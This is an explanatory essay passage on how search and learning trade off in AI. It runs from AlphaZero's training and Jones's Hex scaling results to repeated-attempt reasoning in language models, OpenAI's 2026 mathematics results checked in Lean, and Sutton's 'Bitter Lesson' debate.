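The next simulation tries B, although the network gave A a higher probability. If B ends up with 600 of the 800 visits, A with 150 and C with 50, training pushes the network's probabilities towards 19% for A, 75% for B and 6% for C. The next search then starts from better probabilities and produces better training examples.

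### Fewer positions but more arithmetic

DeepMind trained AlphaZero at chess for nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play 44 million games and another 64 to adjust the network. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which is little for the 64 processor threads it ran on, so the margin is a rough guide. The difference in how the programs searched is much clearer:

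| Program | Positions per second | Time per move | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 3 minutes | 36 billion |
| Stockfish, in the match | 70 million | 1 minute | 4.2 billion |
| AlphaZero, in the match | 80,000 | 1 minute | 4.8 million |
| AlphaZero, in training | 20,000 per chip | 0.04 seconds | 800 |

Deep Blue examined 7,500 positions for each one that AlphaZero examined in the match. AlphaZero also examined few positions in training, by Deep Blue's standard. At 20,000 positions a second each, 5,000 chips would examine about 3 × 10^12 positions in nine hours. Deep Blue could have examined that many in four and a half hours.

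AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish but did roughly several hundred times as much arithmetic. By a rough count of its layers, the network performs about 3 billion operations to score one chess position. Stockfish's 64 threads, at 3 billion cycles a second each, would have spent about 2,700 cycles on a position. AI chips do the network's arithmetic efficiently, so a game search could benefit from them by doing most of its computation in a network.

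Silver and colleagues also suggest that their network worked better with a search that averages over many positions than with alpha-beta because averaging tends to cancel the network's errors. A network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and alpha-beta uses minimax, which can carry the largest such error back to the current move. Earlier programs that combined neural networks with alpha-beta could not compete with programs that used faster, hand-written scoring. In 2020, Stockfish's developers made the combination competitive by adding a small network that runs quickly on ordinary processors to the program's alpha-beta search.

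### Training as a search over weights

Training a network is itself a search. The candidates are the possible settings of the weights, and the test is how well the network's outputs match the examples. AlphaZero's network had more than 20 million weights. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10^6,000,000 candidates.

AlphaZero's training took 700,000 successive steps. At each step, the program took 4,096 positions from its games and calculated how a small increase in each of the network's weights would change the error. A single backward pass through the network gave the answer for all the weights at once, so the program didn't have to test them one by one. It then moved each weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error.

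This search is far from exhaustive, because it skips settings without any proof that they are worse. A different random start leads to a different network, and the final network can still misjudge positions. Samuel's checkers program searched in much the same way when it adjusted its scoring weights.

### Exchanging training for search

More training and more search both make a program stronger, so a developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between them. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and rated them against each other and against a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

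Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect. Each doubling therefore added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two-thirds of games. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a contest where one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins.

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty, black or white, so the number of possible boards grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 130 million. The training needed still grew exponentially, but far more slowly than the work of an exhaustive search.

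On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training reduced the search needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the program was scoring only a single position. A program is trained once but has to search again at every move. At Jones's ratio, reaching a given strength with the least total computation means using slightly more for training than for all later games together. If only a few games are planned, it is better to train less and search more. Jones's explanation for the ratio is that a search has to deal with only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

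*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. If they also hold for larger games, AlphaZero would have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to a hundred times larger. But a larger network takes longer to score each position, which matters when playing time is limited.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

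Language models can also use extra computation when they answer, most simply by writing more. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer does about a hundred times as much work as one that writes 200. The extra tokens let it try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's o1 models introduced this kind of reasoning in September 2024, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* called them the first major improvement on the original GPT-4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* sets a limit of a million tokens per question for the FrontierMath benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

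Another way is to make many attempts and keep one that passes a test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | over 99.999% |
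| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

When p is small, an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts. Training helps by raising p, and in a long argument a small improvement at each step raises it enormously. Suppose a proof has 30 steps with ten choices at each, and one wrong choice ruins it:

| Chance of choosing each step correctly | Chance that the whole proof is right | Attempts for an even chance |
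|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | 10^-30 | 7 × 10^29 |
| 50% | 9 × 10^-10 | 7 × 10^8 |
| 80% | 0.12% | 560 |
| 90% | 4.2% | 16 |

If each step has a chance q of being correct, a proof of d steps takes about (1/q)^d attempts, so 1/q acts as the branching factor. Going from blind guessing among ten options to 80% accuracy cuts the branching factor from 10 to 1.25. A trillionfold gain in speed then adds about 124 steps to the longest proof that can be found, instead of 12. Real proofs take fewer attempts than this, since there are usually several routes and a model can go back and correct a step.

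### When more attempts do not help

The formula fails when attempts are not independent or when p varies between problems. Suppose a model solves ten of a hundred problems on its first attempt. If it has a 10% chance on each problem, ten attempts at each should solve about 65. If it always solves the same ten and never the others, ten attempts at each still solve only ten.

Real results fall between these extremes. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its o3-mini model solved about 9% of FrontierMath problems in one attempt. If every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, and attempts were independent, eight attempts would have solved more than half. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that eight attempts solved only 20%. Letting the model run Python code raised its score to 32%.

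Later results also suggest that better models help more than extra attempts. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, including four that no model had solved before. All earlier runs of every model had solved 13 between them. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, but this doesn't explain the score, because the model did better on the other 20, solving half of them.

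Repeated attempts also help little without a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. If 1% of attempts are right and a checker accepts all of those, but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, about ten of every eleven accepted answers will be wrong. Taking the most common answer requires no checker, but it works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

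### AI mathematics in autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 open mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

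*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classes 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert that very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens, worth $100 to $1,000. If each unsuccessful attempt cost as much, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per result. Solving an earlier set of ten open problems in August was cheaper, at about $2,000 of tokens in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

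Exhaustive search could not have found most of these proofs. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can write 10^25,000 texts of 5,000 tokens, the length of a short paper, but twenty million tokens are enough for only 4,000 of them. Checking individual cases would not have worked for most of the results either, because they are statements about infinitely many objects. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which checking cases might in principle have found. The October results are the best evidence so far that a trained network can solve in a few hours open problems that are hopeless for blind search.

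The guided search found no proof for the other 3,600 or so problems. Because it skips so many possibilities, its failure does not show that no proof exists, as the failure of an exhaustive search would. A statement may be false, or its proof may be one that the model would rarely write.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from training and how much from the computation used on each problem. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not described the model's design, training or the procedure, and argued that the ability might not extend beyond subjects where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI did publish the number of problems attempted, its compute estimates and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but these do not answer Marcus's question. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct applications of the results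 but expected some once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

### What a proof checker adds

OpenAI tested a model on ten research problems in February 2026 and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts cannot review thousands of attempts, so without a machine checker their review would limit the search. Lean, the proof assistant that checked the empty hexagon result, comes with a large library of verified mathematics called Mathlib. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives this library as the main reason for using Lean.

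Lean hardly ever accepts a wrong proof, so a rare success among many failures is easy to find. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have caught this error, the first known in the release, but none of the three manuscripts came with Lean code.

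People still have to make sure that Lean checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

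Reading the statement can be a large job. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who had checked all the important ones. Checking a proof can also require a lot of hardware. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and compiling it took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

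In December 2026 OpenAI released a Lean proof that there is a space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Such a space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The proof passed Lean's check in a separate public build. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the six accompanying papers also claim there are infinitely many such spaces. That result needs a separate check.

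### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster. Researchers tend instead to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, because a typical project is too short to benefit from cheaper computing. This helps at first, but then progress levels off and a more general method overtakes theirs. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

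AlphaZero supports the argument well because it had no opening book, endgame tables or hand-written scoring rules, and it used almost the same settings for three different games. Deep Blue is a weaker example because its search relied on scoring rules that chess experts had helped design.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that researchers had only moved the human work elsewhere, since people still designed the networks and labelled the training pictures. The image networks of the time had a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, and Brooks expected that learning this from examples would take far more computation. He also objected that large training runs were too expensive for universities and that Moore's law was slowing. He argued that solutions should be compared by their total cost, including human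 ingenuity.

Some of these objections have weakened. From 2020, image networks without the built-in assumption performed as well as those with it and used no more computation, although they needed far more training pictures. Brooks was right that ordinary processors were improving more slowly, but training runs kept growing, mainly because companies spent more on them. Falling prices, which Sutton called the ultimate reason for the lesson, contributed less.

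Two later studies, one of 20 years of computer-vision papers and one of reinforcement learning, also support Sutton's argument, according to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that computation and general methods keep winning but asks for which problems. AlphaZero and the mathematics results suggest that they win most easily where a computer can test answers quickly and reliably. A game has a definite winner, so a program can generate as much practice as its developers' computing power allows. Lean gives a similarly definite result for proofs, but few other subjects have such a test.

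Brooks's accounting has also become harder to apply because AI now supplies some of the ingenuity. AI agents wrote much of the code used to set the factoring records of 2026, and a few hundred dollars of computation can now produce a proof that mathematicians had failed to find.
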